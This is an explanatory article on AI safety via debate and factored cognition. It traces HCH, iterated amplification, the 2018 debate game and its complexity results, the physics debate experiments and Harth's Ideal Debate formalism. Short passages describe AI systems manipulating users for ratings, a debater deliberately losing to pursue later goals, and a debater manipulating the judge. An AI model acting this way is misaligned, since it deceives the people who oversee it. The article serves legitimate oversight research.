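# The Ideal Debate Factored Cognition Hypothesis: which questions debate could answer

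## Decomposition and debate before the hypothesis, 2016 to early 2020

The Ideal Debate Factored Cognition Hypothesis says that, for a given human judge and a given set of questions, a debater of unlimited ability can always win by honestly defending the correct answer. Debate is a training method proposed in AI safety research, in which one AI system defends an answer, another attacks it, and a human judge decides who won. Rafael Harth stated the hypothesis on the online forum LessWrong in December 2020, combining older ideas. Paul Christiano had described a way of answering hard questions through many easy ones in January 2016, and he proposed debate with Geoffrey Irving and Dario Amodei in May 2018.

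Both ideas address a gap in how developers train AI systems. Training needs a signal that separates good outputs from bad ones. For some tasks, a program can supply that signal. For example, a program can apply the rules of Go to determine who won. For other tasks, a person supplies it by demonstrating the task or judging the system's output. The gap consists of the remaining tasks, which people can neither demonstrate nor judge. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, called these tasks "beyond human scale" and gave economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples. Six years later, Michael (2024) described much the same situation in *Empirical Progress on Debate*. In his example, an AI system writes a big report on public policy, and the people who should reward or correct it do not understand the science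 behind it.

People training an AI system could wait to see whether a policy it recommends works, but that takes years. They could instead reward something easier to measure, but Christiano and colleagues thought this dangerous, because a system that maximises reported user satisfaction may learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. The problem was therefore how a person could reward correct answers that she could neither find nor check alone.

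### HCH and iterated amplification

Christiano's 2016 answer began with a thought experiment. A man called Hugh has a machine that answers each question exactly as he would if he could use the machine. The imitated Hugh can therefore ask another imitated Hugh questions, and that Hugh can do the same. Christiano called this arrangement HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". HCH can be drawn as a tree of people with limited time, each of whom can pass subquestions down to others like herself and combine their replies, so nobody has to understand the whole problem. Suppose the top question is whether a town should build a bridge at a certain spot. The person at the top might ask whether the ground will bear the piers, and whoever receives that question might ask how deep the clay goes.

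Christiano offered HCH as his most precise definition of a person's considered judgement but conceded that it had many problems. For example, he did not know whether a practical system built on this pattern would be as capable as the learning method behind it.

Ought, a research organisation on whose board Christiano sat, gave the general idea its name, "factored cognition", which covers any mechanism that breaks sophisticated thinking down into many small and mostly independent tasks. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a person who has fifteen minutes for a task and 100 assistants. Each assistant is as able and motivated as she is and also has fifteen minutes, but works so fast that she sees the reply at once. If every assistant also has 100 assistants, the second layer adds 10,000 people, and a third would add a million.

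The independence is the demanding part. A person who works on a hard problem for a month remembers a great deal from one day to the next, but people in Ought's tree can pass on only what fits into a question and a reply. In a progress update, Ought (2018) described its project as exploring whether people can answer difficult questions in small pieces, each tackled by someone who does not know the big picture. By July 2018 it had published a technical review and built two prototypes, Mosaic and Patchwork. In January 2020 it reported an experiment in which each participant saw only one step of an argument.

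An HCH tree needs more people than anyone could hire, so Christiano and colleagues proposed training a model to approximate it. Their method, iterated amplification, starts with a human and an untrained model. The human receives a question, asks the model a useful subquestion, reads the reply, asks further subquestions and then composes an answer. The model trains on the question and the composed answer so that it learns to produce such answers directly. At first its replies are useless, so the human answers the easy questions without them. The model learns to copy those answers. With usable replies to easy questions, the human can then answer slightly harder ones, which the model also learns, and so on. To save human time, a second model learns to imitate how the human splits questions and combines replies, and it produces most of the training data.

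If all goes well, the final model behaves roughly like an exponentially large team of copies of the human. The tree produces training data, and the model may learn to reach the same answers in a quite different way than a team would. Christiano and colleagues counted this as an advantage, because solving the pieces of an interesting problem separately is often much less efficient than treating the problem as a whole.

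They tried the method on five toy tasks. In one, the model sees a rule that shuffles the numbers from 1 to 64 and must say where a given number lands after up to 64 applications of the rule. This question can be split into two: where the number lands halfway through, and where that halfway number lands after the remaining steps. Amplification solved all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown compared with ordinary training on correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to decompose a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But the "human" in these experiments was a hand-written program, and the researchers had picked tasks for which such a program exists. They pointed out that the results did not show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

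### The debate game

Debate came out of an attempt to understand amplification better. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game between two AI agents, Alice and Bob. Both see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent said the most true and useful things. The game is zero-sum, and each agent is trained to win. After training, the user can ask a question and take an agent's opening answer without running the debate.

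The proposal depends entirely on the claim that, in this game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If the claim holds, two strong players should both end up telling the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues said that whether it holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

Their small example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge leans towards Bob because Bali sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge had not thought of either point, so she would have lacked relevant information if she had decided after the second or third statement. The debate ends when one agent resigns because it no longer believes that another statement could change her mind.

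The agents do not list everything that bears on Alaska and Bali, and an agent who switches to Hawaii halfway through loses, because Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska. The full justification of an answer is a tree that contains every point, every reply to it and every reply to the reply, which is more than a person could read. In a debate, two opponents pick one path through the tree for the judge to read, and each wants the path on which the other does worst. Irving and colleagues compared the judge to an amateur who watches two Go professionals play a single game. She cannot evaluate the moves, but she can count the score at the end, which is evidence about them.

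### What a limited judge can check

To find out how much a weak judge can decide from a single path, Irving and colleagues replaced the human with a computer program, h, which reads a statement and outputs true or false. The program has to run in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps can grow no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. On an input of 100 symbols, a program that takes n³ steps needs a million of them, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, too many to finish in practice. Polynomial time is the usual approximation of what a computer can do in practice, and here it represents what a judge can do.

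Working alone, such a judge can answer the questions in P, the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. If an agent can give her evidence, she can also confirm "yes" answers to questions in NP. These are yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a witness, a piece of evidence short enough to read and check in polynomial time. For example, she may be unable to find the solution to an enormous sudoku grid, but she can confirm that one exists by checking a completed grid.

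PSPACE is the class of questions that a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains all of NP, and complexity theorists generally believe it contains much more, though nobody has proved it. One PSPACE question is whether the first player can force a win at Go when the number of turns is limited. A "yes" has no obvious short witness, because a first move wins only if the player has a good continuation against every possible reply.

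Each move in a debate adds a layer to the question that h can settle. Write ∃x for "there is an x" and ∀y for "for every y". If Alice alone produces evidence x, she succeeds when some x makes h say yes. If Bob may then answer with y, she succeeds only when some x makes h say yes whatever y he chooses. More moves give longer alternations:

| Moves before h decides | Alice can win when | Class of questions |
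|---|---|---|
| 0 | h(q) | P |
| 1 | ∃x h(q, x) | NP |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y h(q, x, y) | Σ₂P, one level above NP |
| polynomially many | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … h(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE |

The last row is the 2018 paper's theorem that, for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge such that optimal play in a debate with polynomially many moves solves it. The proof is short and relies on a textbook result that every PSPACE question can be translated into a formula of this alternating kind with a polynomial-time check at the end. Alice and Bob play out the formula, and Alice can force a win exactly when the answer is yes. Debate under these rules cannot solve problems outside PSPACE, because a program can work out who wins by trying all possible transcripts one after another, which takes little more memory than storing one transcript.

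A formula with three letters is enough to see the mechanism. Each letter is 0 or 1, and the claim is

∃x ∀y ∃z: (x or y) and (y or z) and (not y or not z).

The last two brackets together require y and z to differ. Alice claims that the formula is true and chooses x and z. Bob denies it and chooses y. Alice starts with x = 1, which makes the first bracket true regardless of the later choices. Bob picks y = 0, Alice answers z = 1, and the judge substitutes the three values and finds that every bracket is true. If Bob had picked y = 1, Alice would have won with z = 0. If Alice had started with x = 0, Bob would have won with y = 0. If Alice must instead choose z before Bob moves, the formula becomes ∃x ∃z ∀y with the same brackets. Bob can then set y equal to z, so Alice loses whatever she chooses. The new formula is false, and the judge learns this by checking the brackets for the three chosen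 values.

With three letters, the judge could have tried all eight combinations herself. With 100 letters, chosen in turn, the transcript is still only 100 values long, but a written-out plan for Alice would have to cover every way Bob might fill in his fifty letters, about 10¹⁵ cases. That proof is too large for Alice to hand over in full, as she could for an NP question, so the judge relies on Bob to look for a branch where it fails.

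Irving and colleagues also gave an example closer to an ordinary argument, counting the primes in a large range. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to say how many lie in each half, and her figures must add up to seven. The true counts are four and two, so at least one of her figures must be wrong. Say she claims four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Bob challenges the second figure, and she splits it into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob challenges the two, and she claims one prime in {12, 13} and one in {14, 15}. Bob challenges the last claim, and the judge only has to check the additions and whether 14 or 15 is prime. Each round halves the range, so a range of 2¹⁰⁰ numbers takes about 100 rounds.

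### What the result assumes

In this model the judge is limited but never wrong, and the agents have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues listed both as simplifications that better theory should remove. Even one mistake by the judge can change who wins. Suppose that, among the eight possible endings of the three-letter formula, the judge gets one wrong and calls x = 1, y = 0, z = 1 a loss for Alice. Bob can now reply to x = 1 with y = 0, and Alice loses with either value of z. The formula is still true, yet she loses however well she plays. In a large tree, a random error would seldom matter if the players moved at random, but a player who knows where the judge errs will steer the game there.

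The theorem also lets one choose a judge to fit the problem, but a developer has to work with people as they are. Irving and colleagues took their result as evidence that, above some threshold of judging ability, only the strength of the agents limits debate, and they acknowledged that humans might fall below that threshold. People tend to evaluate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. Some questions also depend on many pieces of weak evidence, while a debate follows only one line of argument. In a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, the judge may have to assess an inference whose terms are all new to her. If the agents agree that free functors are left adjoints of forgetful functors, and that forgetful functors and left adjoints are unique, she can conclude that the free functor is unique without knowing what a functor is. Irving and colleagues expected this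 to make readers uneasy, and wondered whether an agent could make a statement that looks logical but hides a flaw.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) later noted in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the 2018 framework needs an honest debater who can simulate an exponential number of steps. They designed protocols in which a polynomial number is enough.

Irving and colleagues did not expect debate to settle every question. Because an honest "we cannot tell" does no harm and a successful lie could be disastrous, they wanted the judge to reward an agent who admits ignorance and can defend the admission. For example, in a debate limited to 100 statements about a very long game, Alice may say that 100 moves will not settle it. Bob then tries to win quickly while Alice tries to hold out. If she lasts 100 moves, she has shown that the question was too deep for a debate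 of that length.

The paper's one formal experiment used an image classifier as the judge, which saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. Given six random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debates, an honest player and a liar took turns revealing pixels, and neither could lie about what a pixel showed. When the liar had to commit to a false digit in advance, the honest player won 88.9% of the debates. When the liar didn't have to commit and could benefit from any mistake by the judge, the figure fell to 74.4%, and a similar problem later appeared in debates with people.

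Debate and amplification have much in common in theory. PSPACE can be defined through games of polynomial length, which correspond to debate, or equivalently through recursion of polynomial depth, which corresponds to amplification. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) draws a similar comparison with factored cognition, since a debate also ends at a claim that a person can easily verify. In amplification, the human, or a model that imitates her, thinks of the subquestions, whereas in debate a trained opponent picks the point of attack, so debate can work even where no human would have thought of the right subquestion. In the holiday example, if the judge can compare two destinations, a debate finds the best one in two moves, because Bob need only name a better place than Alice did. Amplification has to work through the list in a tree that grows deeper with the number of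 places.

### Free-form debates and the rules of 2020

Irving and colleagues had called for experiments with people, and a team at OpenAI ran them in the second half of 2019. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues published the team's results in February 2020 in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*. Human experts stood in for the powerful AI systems. The team reasoned that paying a physicist according to how good her answers look to a layperson encourages lazy and incorrect answers, and that a scheme that fixes this for physicists might also fix it for machines.

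The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need a careful grasp of concepts but little calculation. For example, one problem is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. One debater defended the right answer honestly, and the other defended a worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate.

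At first the debaters wrote free text, in turns of up to 350 characters, and paid online workers judged the transcripts. The workers hurried, so the team brought in clever, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. The debates still did not work reliably. The honest debater was supposed to find the flaw in the other's argument and press her opponent on it, but the dishonest debater ignored awkward questions, claimed not to understand them, or answered with new questions, and the judge lost track of which objections had received a reply. Sometimes the dishonest debater was first to divide up the problem, and did so in a misleading way. Each claim made within that division could then be true, and the honest debater spent the debate attacking the division without ever presenting her own.

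Barnes and colleagues responded with rules that force a debate to narrow. In each round, both debaters argue at the same time, each making two to four short claims of no more than 250 characters in total. Each may then object to parts of the other's argument. The debater under attack either concedes an objection or challenges it, which stakes the whole debate on it. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, and everything else is dropped. When the debate reaches a depth limit or no challenged objection remains, the judge decides the last round, and whoever wins that round wins the debate. To be cautious, the team let the dishonest debater choose which challenged objection to pursue.

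The team also told the judge to assume that one of the two debaters is perfectly honest, though this may be false in training. They argued that the assumption doesn't damage the incentives, because if honesty beats every dishonest strategy under it, then honesty is the best strategy. They were less sure that training would lead to honesty. Two dishonest debaters might get no reward for becoming somewhat less dishonest, and then neither would learn to be honest.

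Narrowing the debate exposed a new problem, ambiguity. A claim taken out of context can mean several things, and 250 characters leave little room to say which. Suppose the dishonest debater argues that X is true and implies Y, so Y is true. X might be true on one reading but imply Y only on another, on which X is false. The debater can then use whichever reading suits the step under attack. This happened in a debate about an iceberg containing an air bubble. The dishonest debater wrote that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the total displacement need not, so the water need not spill. If it means the ice and the air together, its displacement does not increase. The honest debater could see the trick but could not reliably explain it to the judge within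 the character limit.

The judge cannot punish all ambiguity, since the honest debater will also write ambiguous things. Asking for clarification works in easy cases, but not when a concept would take more text to define precisely than the judge can read. Barnes and colleagues compared these hard cases to a computation whose intermediate states are too large to write out in the debate. The dishonest debater describes the beginning, middle and end in general terms. Each half is consistent with some way of filling in the details, but no single way fits both, so the honest debater cannot tell which half to attack.

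Their remedy was cross-examination. A debater can question a copy of her opponent, taken when the opponent made the claim and ignorant of everything since. She can ask several times, outside the main debate, and show the judge the answer she finds most useful. In the iceberg debate, she asks whether "displacement" covers the ice alone or the ice and the air. The copy does not know which step she plans to attack, so it cannot tailor its answer to avoid the attack. If copies consistently answer "the ice alone", she attacks the inference to the spilled water. If they say "ice and air", she attacks the claim that the thing sinks lower, because the air escapes. If they disagree with one another, she shows the judge the contradiction. The liar in the digit experiment had done much worse when forced to commit in advance. Cross-examination forces a debater to commit to a whole argument in the same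 way, and the judge does not have to read all of it.

In the complexity model, this extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of questions where a "yes" answer has a witness that may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. Such a witness can be too long to show to the judge, but copies who cannot communicate can be asked about any part of it. To answer consistently, they must all have the same witness in mind, just as suspects questioned in separate rooms must have agreed on one story.

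People cannot be copied, so the team needed substitutes. In one version, a debater who caught her opponent changing an answer to suit the later debate could have both replay the debate from that point, which only works if both play in good faith. Another version, which had not been tried yet, used teams of two, with the partners kept outside the room. Cross-examination seemed to help in the physics debates, though Barnes and colleagues still found plenty of easy failures and tested mostly among themselves. They also suspected that the game has no equilibrium, because each debater would want to be unpredictable to the opponent's copies while agreeing with her own.

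However much questioning is allowed, a dishonest debater can still offer an argument so long or confusing that neither side understands it, and an honest debater who is sure it contains a mistake may be unable to say where. By the end of 2020 this was called the obfuscated arguments problem. It arises only for debaters with limited abilities, and the debaters in Harth's hypothesis have no such limits.

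## The Ideal Debate game, November 2020

HCH is an ideal version of iterated amplification, without the practical problems of training a model. Debate had no equivalent in 2020, and Harth set out to supply one in a series of posts on factored cognition that began on 30 November. In *Preface to the Sequence on Factored Cognition*, Harth (2020) wrote that he was one person who had just finished a master's degree, while Ought had at least five members and had worked on the subject for several years. Ought mostly ran experiments, so he tried mathematics instead. The first post after the preface defines a game called Ideal Debate.

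### The rules

The game starts with a question in English. The first debater gives an answer and explains it with a list of statements that together establish the answer. The second debater picks one statement from the list. The first debater then either explains that statement with a new list, from which the second debater again picks one statement, or declares the debate over. When the debate is over, the judge tries to verify the last statement the second debater picked. If the judge succeeds, the first debater wins. Otherwise, the second debater wins.

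The prime-counting debate of 2018 worked in roughly the same way, since Alice kept splitting her count and Bob chose which part to challenge. But the judge in that debate also checked every addition along the way. In Harth's game, each addition is a statement on a list, and the judge checks it only if the debate ends on that statement.

The second debater does much less than Bob did in the original proposal. She offers no rival answer and makes no arguments, and only points to parts of the first debater's argument. Both debaters are maximally powerful, meaning that they can search through every possible explanation of a statement and choose among them. The judge is an ordinary human. Harth assumed at this stage that the first debater is honest, so her answer and all her explanations are true. The second debater presumably picks the part of the argument that the judge is least able to verify.

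The first debater must end the game after a finite number of steps. Without this rule, she could answer every challenge with another explanation and never face the judge. The rule sets no limit in advance, so a debate may have any finite number of rounds, and an explanation may contain any finite number of statements. The 2018 theorem allowed only polynomially many moves.

The first debater loses if the judge is unsure about the last statement. When another researcher summarised the judge's task as evaluating whether the statement is true or not, Harth objected that this made it sound symmetrical. The judge decides whether she is very confident that the statement is true, and "80% confident" is not enough. If doubt counted in the first debater's favour, she could win by steering the debate to something that nobody can check. However, the rule also means that a true answer loses whenever the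 judge finds the last statement merely plausible.

### Why the inference is on the list

An explanation for a statement s is a finite sequence of statements (s₁, …, sₙ, sₙ₊₁) whose last member is "s₁, …, sₙ imply s". Harth called this last member the implication statement.

For example, let s be "the shop is closed now". The first debater offers s₁, "the shop closes at six", and s₂, "it is seven o'clock". Someone could accept both and still think the shop is open, perhaps because it stays open late in December. If the explanation contained only s₁ and s₂, she could reject s without rejecting either entry, and the second debater would have nothing to point to. The definition therefore requires a third entry, s₃, "s₁ and s₂ imply s", which she rejects. Nobody can accept all three entries and still reject s, so every dispute about a claim becomes a dispute about some entry in its explanation.

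If the second debater points to s₃, the first debater explains it like any other statement. She might say that the shop keeps the same hours every day of the year and does not reopen in the evening, and that these two facts imply s₃. The new list has its own implication statement, which the second debater can also point to, and this can continue for as long as the first debater keeps explaining. Since the first debater has to stop at some point, she needs to reach an implication plain enough for the judge to verify without help, such as that a shop that closed at six and has not reopened is closed at seven.

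Harth could have given the second debater a special move for denying that an inference holds, and kept the lists for facts. He thought this would be a mistake, because he saw no sharp line between facts and implications. In the shop example, a doubtful inference reduced to ordinary facts about opening hours. In mathematics, conversely, apparent facts can be implications. The claim that there are infinitely many primes follows from the axioms of set theory, so strictly speaking a debate about it consists entirely of implications, though most of them feel like plain statements about numbers. Harth's rules treat all claims alike, so they don't have to specify which are facts and which are implications, as they would with a special move.

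### Cognition Spaces

Harth defined a Cognition Space to describe what a given judge h can and cannot follow. It is a pair (S_h, d_h), where S_h is the set of everything the judge would consider a statement, including all implication statements, and d_h assigns each statement a positive number, its difficulty. Both depend only on the judge, so a physicist and a lawyer have different Cognition Spaces. Difficulty matters only relative to what the judge can manage, so Harth later set the difficulty of the hardest statement the judge can verify to 1.

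Difficulty measures how hard it is for the judge to verify that a statement is true. A statement she understands at once can still be very difficult. For example, most people who know what a prime number is can understand the statement that, for any finite set of primes, one can construct another prime outside it, but far fewer could verify it unaided.

A list of statements explains s only if S_h contains the statement that they imply s. Whether the explanation is useful depends on the difficulties of these statements, including the implication. Suppose the first debater can explain s₀ either by s₁ and s₂ or by s₃, s₄ and s₅. Besides s₀ itself, the judge's space contains these five statements and two implication statements, one for each route. Suppose also that s₁ and s₂ have difficulties of 0.2 and 0.3, but the statement that they imply s₀ has a difficulty of 4, while every statement on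 the other route, including the implication, has a difficulty of 0.9. If the first debater takes the first route, the second debater can point to its implication, and the first debater loses if she can't explain it in easier terms, even though this route is shorter and rests on easier facts. On the second route, the judge can verify whatever the second debater picks, though none of it is as easy as s₁ or s₂.

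A debate traces a path through this space. Harth wrote a path as

(((s₀), S₁, …, Sₙ), s_final),

where s₀ is the answer and S₁ is the explanation for it. Each later S explains one statement from the list before it, and s_final is the statement in Sₙ that the judge tries to verify. He defined the difficulty of the whole path as d_h(s_final), the difficulty of its last statement, because the judge does not have to verify anything else. A debate can therefore pass through statements with difficulties of 50, 20 and 7 and still count as easy if it ends at 0.4.

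### A debate about prime numbers

Harth illustrated the game with a debate about whether there are infinitely many primes. The version below is a partial reconstruction that keeps his claim that one can construct a further prime from any finite set of primes. It ends, as his does, with a statement that begins "Now, we have y = a·b". The steps in between follow the usual proof. *There Are Infinitely Many Primes* gives the central construction, which is to multiply the primes in the set and add 1. The reconstruction includes the implication statements, which Harth's diagram omitted to save space. "Product of primes" also covers a single prime.

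| Statement to explain | Explanation by the first debater | Second debater points to |
|---|---|---|
| There are infinitely many primes | **A1.** For any finite set of primes, one can construct a prime outside the set. **A2.** A1 implies that there are infinitely many primes. | A1 |
| A1 | Let p₁, …, pₙ be the primes in the set, and let N = p₁·…·pₙ + 1. **B1.** None of p₁, …, pₙ divides N. **B2.** Every whole number above 1 is a product of primes. **B3.** B1 and B2 imply A1. | B2 |
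| B2 | Let y be a whole number above 1 such that every whole number from 2 to y − 1 is a product of primes. **C1.** Then y is also a product of primes. **C2.** C1 implies B2. | C1 |
| C1 | **D1.** If y is prime, y is a product of primes. **D2.** If y is not prime, y is a product of primes. **D3.** D1 and D2 imply C1. | D2 |
| D2 | Suppose y is not prime. **E1.** Then y = a·b, where a and b are whole numbers above 1 and below y. **E2.** Both are products of primes, a = a₁·…·aⱼ and b = b₁·…·bₖ. **E3.** Now, we have y = a·b = a₁·…·aⱼ·b₁·…·bₖ, so y is a product of primes. **E4.** E1, E2 and E3 imply D2. | E3 |

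The first debater ends the debate at E3, and the judge has to decide whether multiplying two products of primes gives another product of primes. She might try 60, which is 6·10. Since 6 = 2·3 and 10 = 2·5, 60 = 2·3·2·5. This works for any two such numbers, because multiplying them combines their prime factors into one product. A judge who remembers multiplication from school can confirm this, so the first debater wins.

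The judge has verified one of the table's fourteen labelled statements. She didn't have to check that N has the property B1 gives it, or why finding a new prime for every finite set means that there are infinitely many primes. She also didn't have to check the induction from C1 to B2, or that a number which is not prime splits into two smaller numbers that are products of primes. She relied on the second debater, who could have pointed to any of these statements if it had offered a better chance of winning.

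A second debater playing to win might well choose differently. If she points to B1, the first debater can reply that N is 1 more than a multiple of each prime in the set, so dividing N by any of them leaves a remainder of 1. For the set {2, 3, 5}, N is 31, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 2, 3 or 5. Here N is itself a new prime, but it isn't always. For {2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13}, N is 30,031, which is 59·509, so the new primes are 59 and 509. The first debater needs B2 because the simpler claim that N is always prime would lose the debate.

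If the judge doesn't know induction, C2 is probably a better target than E3. The first debater would have to explain that C1 shows that 2 is a product of primes, then that 3 is too because everything below it is, then 4, and so on up to any number. A mathematician would find C2 as easy as E3. Which branch is harder, and whether the argument is safe, therefore depends on the judge. Harth pointed out that not everyone could judge his example, because it requires some familiarity with mathematical notation and some skill in logical thinking. He thought the important question was how the difficulty grows as the questions become more complex.

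The first debater can also choose between proofs. *Proof that there are infinitely many primes* assumes that all the primes can be listed and then derives a contradiction from their product plus 1. The arithmetic is nearly the same, but the top-level explanation is different. The judge may have to reason about a complete list of primes, which cannot exist, whereas A1 is about a finite set that she can write down. Harth later described constructing an additional prime as the less confusing way to put the same problem. A maximally powerful first debater would compare these and any other proofs and choose the one that leaves this particular judge with the least to do.

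### Hiding complexity

Two of the fourteen statements, A1 and A2, use a new prime without describing it. A1 is the claim that there is a prime outside the set, and A2 uses that claim to conclude that there are infinitely many primes. Neither statement needs to mention the number N, which appears only after the second debater has challenged A1. By then, A2 is no longer part of the debate.

Harth called this "hiding complexity" and had written a post about it just before the series. In it he tried to distinguish solving part of a problem from merely making progress on the whole. His criterion was how briefly the result can be stated, counting only what is needed for the rest of the work. A chess player who thinks about a position for an hour may have many small insights that cannot be summarised briefly. If she instead examines a single bishop move and finds that it loses, she can state the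 result in three or four words, however long the analysis took.

He compared this with a 900,000-line software project. If an amateur can write a correct 50-line procedure in an hour, the project seems to need 18,000 hours, or six weeks for 100 amateurs working 30 hours a week. Harth guessed that this estimate was too low by a factor of at least 20, because each line is harder to write when it may interact with all the others. If the project splits into three 300,000-line parts that use each other only through short specifications, a team working on one part needs only the specifications of the other two. Its job is then only slightly harder than writing a separate 300,000-line program. Harth added that real projects seldom split so neatly and that finding the split is part of the work.

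In a debate, the properties that the first debater states for an object serve as its specification. Suppose a long proof needs a function with two properties. The first debater claims that such a function exists and bases the rest of her argument on those properties. If the second debater challenges the rest of the argument, the judge may never see the function's construction, which could take pages. If the second debater challenges the function's existence, the first debater has to give the construction, but the judge no longer has to follow what the function was for.

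Later in the series Harth worked through an exercise in linear algebra that shows both cases. Let T be a linear map on seven-dimensional space, a rule that turns each vector into another and respects addition and scaling. T² applies T twice, and I leaves every vector as it is. The exercise is to prove that T² + T + I is not nilpotent, which means that no number of repetitions turns every vector into zero. An honest first debater could explain this in three statements:

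1. There is a vector v, not zero, that T simply multiplies by some real number λ.
2. There is a positive number α such that T² + T + I multiplies v by α.
3. Statements 1 and 2 imply that T² + T + I is not nilpotent.

If the second debater points to statement 3, the judge has to learn what "nilpotent" means and see that repeated multiplication by a positive number never turns v into zero. She doesn't need to know where α came from. If the second debater points to statement 2, the first debater reveals that α is λ² + λ + 1, which equals (λ + ½)² + ¾. A square is never negative, so α is at least ¾. If the debate then narrows to whether the two expressions are equal, the judge can confirm it with school algebra and forget about nilpotent maps. Statement 1 follows from a textbook theorem, which she could look up without understanding its proof.

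Harth had first written the same proof as seven claims in a row, in the order of his original solution. That version put the calculation of α alongside the main argument, so the judge might have to deal with the formula for α while following what α was supposed to achieve. He preferred the nested version because it separates them. In his view, a powerful first debater wins mainly by reducing concepts to the properties that the current argument uses.

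### Can the judge read the last statement?

One reader of Harth's post tried to judge the primes debate as the game asks, by looking only at the last statement. He could not, because the statement mentions y, a and b, and he had to go back up the transcript to find out what they were, with y defined two levels higher. Someone who had followed the whole debate would know, but the game's promised advantage was that the judge would have to look at only a small part of it. The reader found the same problem in an everyday example from the post, which contained phrases such as "this topic" and "those five" that mean nothing out of context. A second reader asked where definitions belong in the game and whether they count as statements.

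Harth accepted the first reader's observation, said that the post had wrongly suggested that a statement is the same thing as the words that express it, and added two paragraphs to correct this. He wrote that a statement is a definite claim, and the words in the transcript are only a string that stands for it. The string "y = a·b" can express one claim in a debate about primes and another in a debate about the area of a field, each with its own difficulty. In E3, the judge therefore verifies the claim about the particular y, a and b that the first debater introduced earlier, rather than the bare string. A statement that is short on the page can also be very difficult to verify, because it may depend on any amount of context.

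Harth replied to the second reader that definitions are not part of the model. The lines in the table that introduce N and y are not among the numbered statements, and the second debater cannot point to them. The model assumes that the first debater uses her terms consistently. Harth thought that Ideal Debate could include cross-examination to enforce this consistency, which is the purpose Barnes and colleagues had devised it for. With cross-examination, the first debater could even postulate a set at the start and specify its properties only once the argument needs them.

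The reply preserves the definition of the game, but it puts the reader's difficulty into d_h. Harth acknowledged that later statements will tend to be harder to verify, because they depend on more concepts from earlier in the debate. But he argued that the judge would still not have to deal with the entire problem, because the first debater can keep hiding complexity along the way. To judge E3, for example, one needs to know what y, a and b are, but not what N is, even though N came first. The example supports his claim for this proof, but the formalism does not show that the necessary context stays small in general, because it takes the difficulty of each statement as given and does not separate out the part that comes from context. Harth considered modelling the effect of context explicitly but decided he probably did not need to.

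### What the game leaves out

Harth listed four practical problems that Ideal Debate leaves out. One is ambiguity, which made honest debaters lose in the physics experiments. In his game every string stands for one definite claim, so a first debater cannot change the meaning of "displacement" from one step to the next.

Trained systems may also have a goal other than winning the current debate, which is the only goal of the debaters in the ideal game. Harth's example is an agent that tries to bring about more debates in the future. Such an agent might lose on purpose, or choose an answer for its later effects.

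The first debater might also manipulate the judge instead of informing her, and a second debater who can only point has no way to warn her.

Finally, real debaters start out weak. Harth expected them to become very strong eventually if the training signal is accurate, but that signal comes from debates they play while still learning. A weak first debater may know the right answer but fail to find an explanation the judge can follow, and a weak second debater may overlook the one statement the judge could not have verified. The ideal game assumes two players who make neither mistake, so it cannot show whether training would produce such players.

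## The hypothesis and its equivalence to recursive explainability, December 2020

If neither debater makes mistakes, the winner of a debate depends only on which explanations exist and which statements the judge can verify. In his next post, Harth used this fact to state the exact condition under which an honest first debater is sure to win. He then proved that this condition is equivalent to one that doesn't involve debaters. Under the second condition, every correct answer has an explanation, the statements in it have explanations of their own, and so on until the judge can verify everything that remains.

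### Debate trees

A transcript covers only what was said in one debate. In the primes debate, the second debater pointed to A1, so the transcript contains the first debater's explanation for A1 but not the one she would have given for A2. A reader needs her complete plan to find out whether she can win against every choice the second debater could make.

Harth called such a plan a debate tree. The answer, s₀, is at the top, with the first debater's explanation for it underneath. For each statement in that explanation, the plan contains either a further explanation or nothing. If the second debater points to a statement with no further explanation, the first debater will end the debate.

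Formally, a debate tree is a pair (V, E). Each member of V is a node, which is a finite sequence of statements, and each member of E is an edge from one node to another. Exactly one route leads from the top node, the root, to any other node. Three conditions apply:

1. The root is a sequence of one statement, (s₀).
2. Every edge runs from a node to an explanation for one of the statements in that node.
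3. Each statement in a node has at most one explanation attached to it.

The last condition reflects the rules of the game, since the first debater can give only one explanation when the second debater points to a statement. The Cognition Space may contain many others, and choosing differently among them gives a different tree. The smallest tree consists of the root alone, which means that the first debater gives her answer and treats it as self-evident. (The rules of the game required her to explain the answer at least once, but Harth's trees drop this requirement.)

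The first debater loses nothing by fixing her plan in advance, because she can prepare a reply to every choice open to her opponent. A chess player could likewise write down a reply to every possible sequence of an opponent's moves and let a friend play from the list. Once the first debater has chosen her tree, the second debater alone decides which path the debate takes.

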